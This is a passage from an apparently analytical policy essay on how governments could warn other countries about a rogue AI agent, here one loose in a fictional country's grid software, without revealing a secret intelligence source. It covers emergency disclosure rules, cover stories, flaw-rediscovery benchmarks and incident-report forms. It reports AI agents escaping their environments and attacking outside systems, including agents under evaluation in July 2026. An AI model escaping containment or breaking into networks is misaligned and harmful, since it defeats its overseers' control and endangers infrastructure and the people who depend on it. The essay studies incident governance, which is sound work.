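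Washington will need the director's approval to tell Kelland about Corvane directly, because the intelligence concerns the recipient's own country. It wouldn't need approval if Kelland had asked in advance to hear about runaway agents on its territory. The agreement between Washington and Beijing probably doesn't count as such a request, because Bessent described alerts about the sender's own models.

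### Is it an emergency?

Officials could use ODNI's emergency procedure to warn Maravia without waiting for the usual approvals, but it isn't clear that the agent qualifies. One example in the guidance is a situation expected within the next 24 hours that "could" damage a friendly country's critical infrastructure. Read literally, the example requires the situation to be expected within a day, but the damage only has to be possible. The agent seems to fit because it is already inside the networks.

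However, the procedure also requires an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the United States. A blackout can kill hospital patients, but an agent that has left the breakers alone for three days may never touch them. An official could reasonably argue for or against sending the warning. Reading the requirement broadly seems better for incidents like this, because there may be no further sign before a blackout.

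Slow harms fit the procedure much less well. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms with no clear beginning or end "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No official could say what day to expect that harm. The researchers propose watching for an abnormal rise in its rate, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Warnings about such harms can usually wait seven working days, so they don't need the emergency procedure.

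Incidents are awkward to handle when the harm could be sudden but nobody knows when it might happen. If criminals steal a model's weights, they might use them tomorrow, next year or never. Gomez and colleagues argue that officials should act before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Their argument is persuasive, but a US official who accepts it still has to satisfy the 24-hour test or use the ordinary procedure.

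An agency could draft a standard tearline for each of these types of incident and have its disclosure officers review it in advance. When an incident happened, the officers would only have to check the name of the software, the signs to look for and the fix.

An unclassified tearline also avoids a problem with emergency release. Intelligence released in an emergency keeps its original classification, and ODNI wants the recipient to keep, return or destroy it as instructed. Maravia could return a Secret document but would have trouble recalling advice it had already sent to technicians at 40 power companies.

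### Finding the flaw again

The agency could also create an innocent explanation for the warning by asking researchers who know nothing about the intercept to examine Ampline. If they find the flaw, they can report it to the maker, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw in 2020. Their research is then a real cover source. The report is honest but incomplete, because it omits why the agency chose Ampline that week.

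Corvane's security staff might ask how likely such a coincidence was. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that find software flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw in a given week is about 0.11%.

Suppose that Corvane's staff initially see a 1% chance that an agency is listening to their calls. They think a listening agency would cause a public report of the flaw within a week with a probability of 0.8. They also assume that no victim has noticed the agent, so the only other explanation is an independent discovery. When the report appears, Bayes' rule gives:

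> (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.0011) = 88%

The cover story has failed, but AI may be making it more common for separate groups to find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and fix flaws in real software without human help, and that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat as saying that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still supposed to be secret.

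If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery to 50%, the chance for a single week would rise to 1.3%, and Corvane's suspicion after the report would be 38%. That is much better for the agency, but still 38 times the starting level. The timing exposes the source even when the discovery is ordinary. The researchers could make the choice of Ampline look less deliberate by examining ten grid programs and publishing all the flaws together, but this would take longer.

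They may also fail to find the flaw. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested this on six flaws associated with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, in widely used software such as Linux. They gave three other models the files that contained each flaw, without describing the flaw, and let each model try three times.

| Model | Correct flaw found, out of 18 attempts |
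|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 |

All six successes came from just two of the flaws. The models often picked something else in the file that looked suspicious. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 was supposed to find one flaw but found another real flaw from the set in the same file.

Rediscovery could give false reassurance if the agency's researchers found a different flaw in Ampline's login page. If the maker fixed that flaw, Maravia's power companies would turn remote login back on while the agent continued to use the original one. The agency can prevent this by comparing the flaw its researchers found with the one in the intercept, provided the engineer described it in enough detail. But if the agency tells the researchers which flaw to look for, the discovery is no longer independent.

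The experiment probably understates what an agency could do today. David and Gervais allowed only short runs and spent about $150 on all 54 attempts, while an agency could spend thousands of dollars. At least one model was old, since the identifier they give for Claude Opus dates from May 2025. But an agency has to succeed within days, on a particular flaw, in software it may first have to buy.

Even a successful search may not help in time. By convention, researchers often give the maker 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish the details. Lbath and colleagues add that in companies, a fix for software on users' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Grid operators would need the advice to turn off remote login long before then.

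### Making another model fail the same way

A government institute could try to reproduce the failure instead of looking for the flaw. It could put Ampline on a sealed network, give an American agent a task there and see whether it breaks through the login page. If it does, Washington can truthfully write, "In our tests, an AI agent broke into Ampline 6 through its remote-login page." Kelland would find this unremarkable from a government that tests AI models.

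This also allows the sender to mention AI, because the test explains both how the Americans knew about the flaw and why they expected an agent to use it. A discovery by ordinary software researchers would explain only how they knew about the flaw.

The warning now describes only what an agent can do, although the agency knows that one is probably doing it already. A power company that reads about a test result may wait until next month to discuss it. Officials can add that operators should act today, but a careful reader will wonder why a test result is so urgent. The agency could give Maravia the original tearline privately and publish only the test result, if it trusts Maravia not to compare the two in public.

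The institute should treat a successful reproduction as useful evidence but give a failed one almost no weight. If the American agent never attacks the login page, that would not show that the engineer was exaggerating or that the danger is confined to Corvane's model, though officials may read it that way. The three models in David and Gervais's experiment differed sharply on the same files, and a small change in the task or the tools could also change what an agent does.

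The test may also reveal more than officials intend. A rival would learn that the institute has a working copy of Ampline and an agent that can break into it.

The test itself carries some danger. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their environment and then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that deliberately recreates a grid attack needs a very secure network, and building one could easily take longer than Maravia can wait.

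### One notice among many

A single warning about grid software looks suspicious partly because governments send so few. If Washington sent two a year at random times, only about 4% of weeks would contain one, so a warning just after the engineer's call would stand out. With 100 a year, about 85% of weeks would contain at least one, and Kelland could learn very little from the timing.

For this to work, the notices have to resemble one another. If 98 of the 100 are about chatbots, the week's notice about Ampline is as conspicuous as before. The notices also have to be true and worth reading. AI systems now find so many flaws that officials should have enough material, but a recipient that gets two notices a week may stop opening them.

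Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would create regular exchanges between Washington and Beijing. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that would routinely share information, set up notification procedures and review past incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh proposed a channel that officials would keep using between emergencies.

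Routine notices would probably help protect sources, though neither proposal presents them that way. Elmgren and Koh also want to limit the channel to factual, technical information and to exclude attribution and intelligence exchange. An American official who was asked how Washington knew something could then cite that rule and decline to answer, without seeming evasive about one particular incident. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose are riskier for sources, because "How did you find out?" is a natural question to ask there.

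Routine reporting takes months or years to establish, so it can't help with an incident next week. It may also stop when the two governments quarrel, and after a gap of six months the next notice would stand out again. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001.

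Reports from the public would also help protect the source. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If a government ran a well-used telephone line for reporting incidents, a tip from a technician would be a believable explanation for many warnings, and the government wouldn't have to claim that any particular warning came from one.

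More notices also give a rival more chances to set the kind of trap described earlier. Kelland's security service could have an engineer describe an imaginary escape on the telephone and see whether an American notice follows.

The agency could make it a rule never to issue a warning based on a single secret source. An imaginary incident would leave no traces at a victim to corroborate the secret report, so the trap would fail. But the rule would also have prevented the warning to Maravia, which rested on one call. Under a less strict rule, the agency would warn the possible victims first and tell the developer's government only after somebody had found the agent.

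Searching for the flaw also helps a little. If the researchers find it, they know that at least this part of the story is true, and the warning will be useful to somebody even if Kelland staged the rest. If they don't find it, they learn little, just as they would from a failed reproduction. Kelland could also use a real flaw as bait. The agency would then have to choose between losing the source and leaving power companies exposed, and it might not know this was a trap.

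Sending ordinary notices on a fixed day, say every Thursday, would make their timing less informative. A rival would learn only that the information arrived before that Thursday. Urgent warnings couldn't wait for the schedule, though, and their timing reveals the most.

### What should an alert form ask for?

Routine notices will probably follow a standard form. The governments don't appear to have published one for the US-China channel, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 show what it might contain. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on work by the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries), the AI Incident Database, and CSET (a research center at Georgetown University). Sidhu and colleagues summarize CSET's components as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who or what the incident affected, and the context.

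Most of these forms are meant for companies reporting to their own government, and those companies have no reason to hide how they detected an incident. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), asks for the date and time of detection. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The proposed notice is modeled partly on the nuclear industry's, in which companies must describe the event and give its date and time.

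Sidhu and colleagues have the most detailed template. It asks the reporter to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and to describe what the system did without explaining why. These are good habits for any warning. But some of its fields could expose a secret source if a government copied them into a notice to a rival:

| Field | What it could reveal about the Ampline warning | A safer substitute |
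|---|---|---|
| Date of detection | The day of the engineer's call | The date on which the information was last correct |
| Reporter's role, such as developer or user | The detection route | Nothing, in any notice |
| Model name and version | Access to Corvane | The model's name only when it is the sender's own |
| "Known" beside the start date | Somebody saw the agent get out | One confidence level for the whole notice |

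If officials leave a field blank only when the source is secret, a rival can tell from the blank that there is a secret source. A rival that receives 50 notices with a detection date and one without will know which one to investigate. The two governments should therefore drop the sensitive fields from every notice, including those about their own models.

The remaining text is fairly short and covers the affected software, what the intruder does, the signs to search for, the recommended action, the sender's confidence and a contact for questions. It is close to the tearline for Maravia and probably enough for a power company, but it would offer little to a developer trying to learn why the agent got out.

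Sidhu and colleagues would let reporters file an initial report and add detail later. This may be the most useful feature to copy, because a sender could start with imprecise facts and add precise ones as safer sources appeared. On 3 June Washington could warn about remote login in Ampline. If Norlight's technicians found the maintenance accounts on 5 June and Maravia agreed to share them, the next notice could list the account names, because they would then have come from Norlight.
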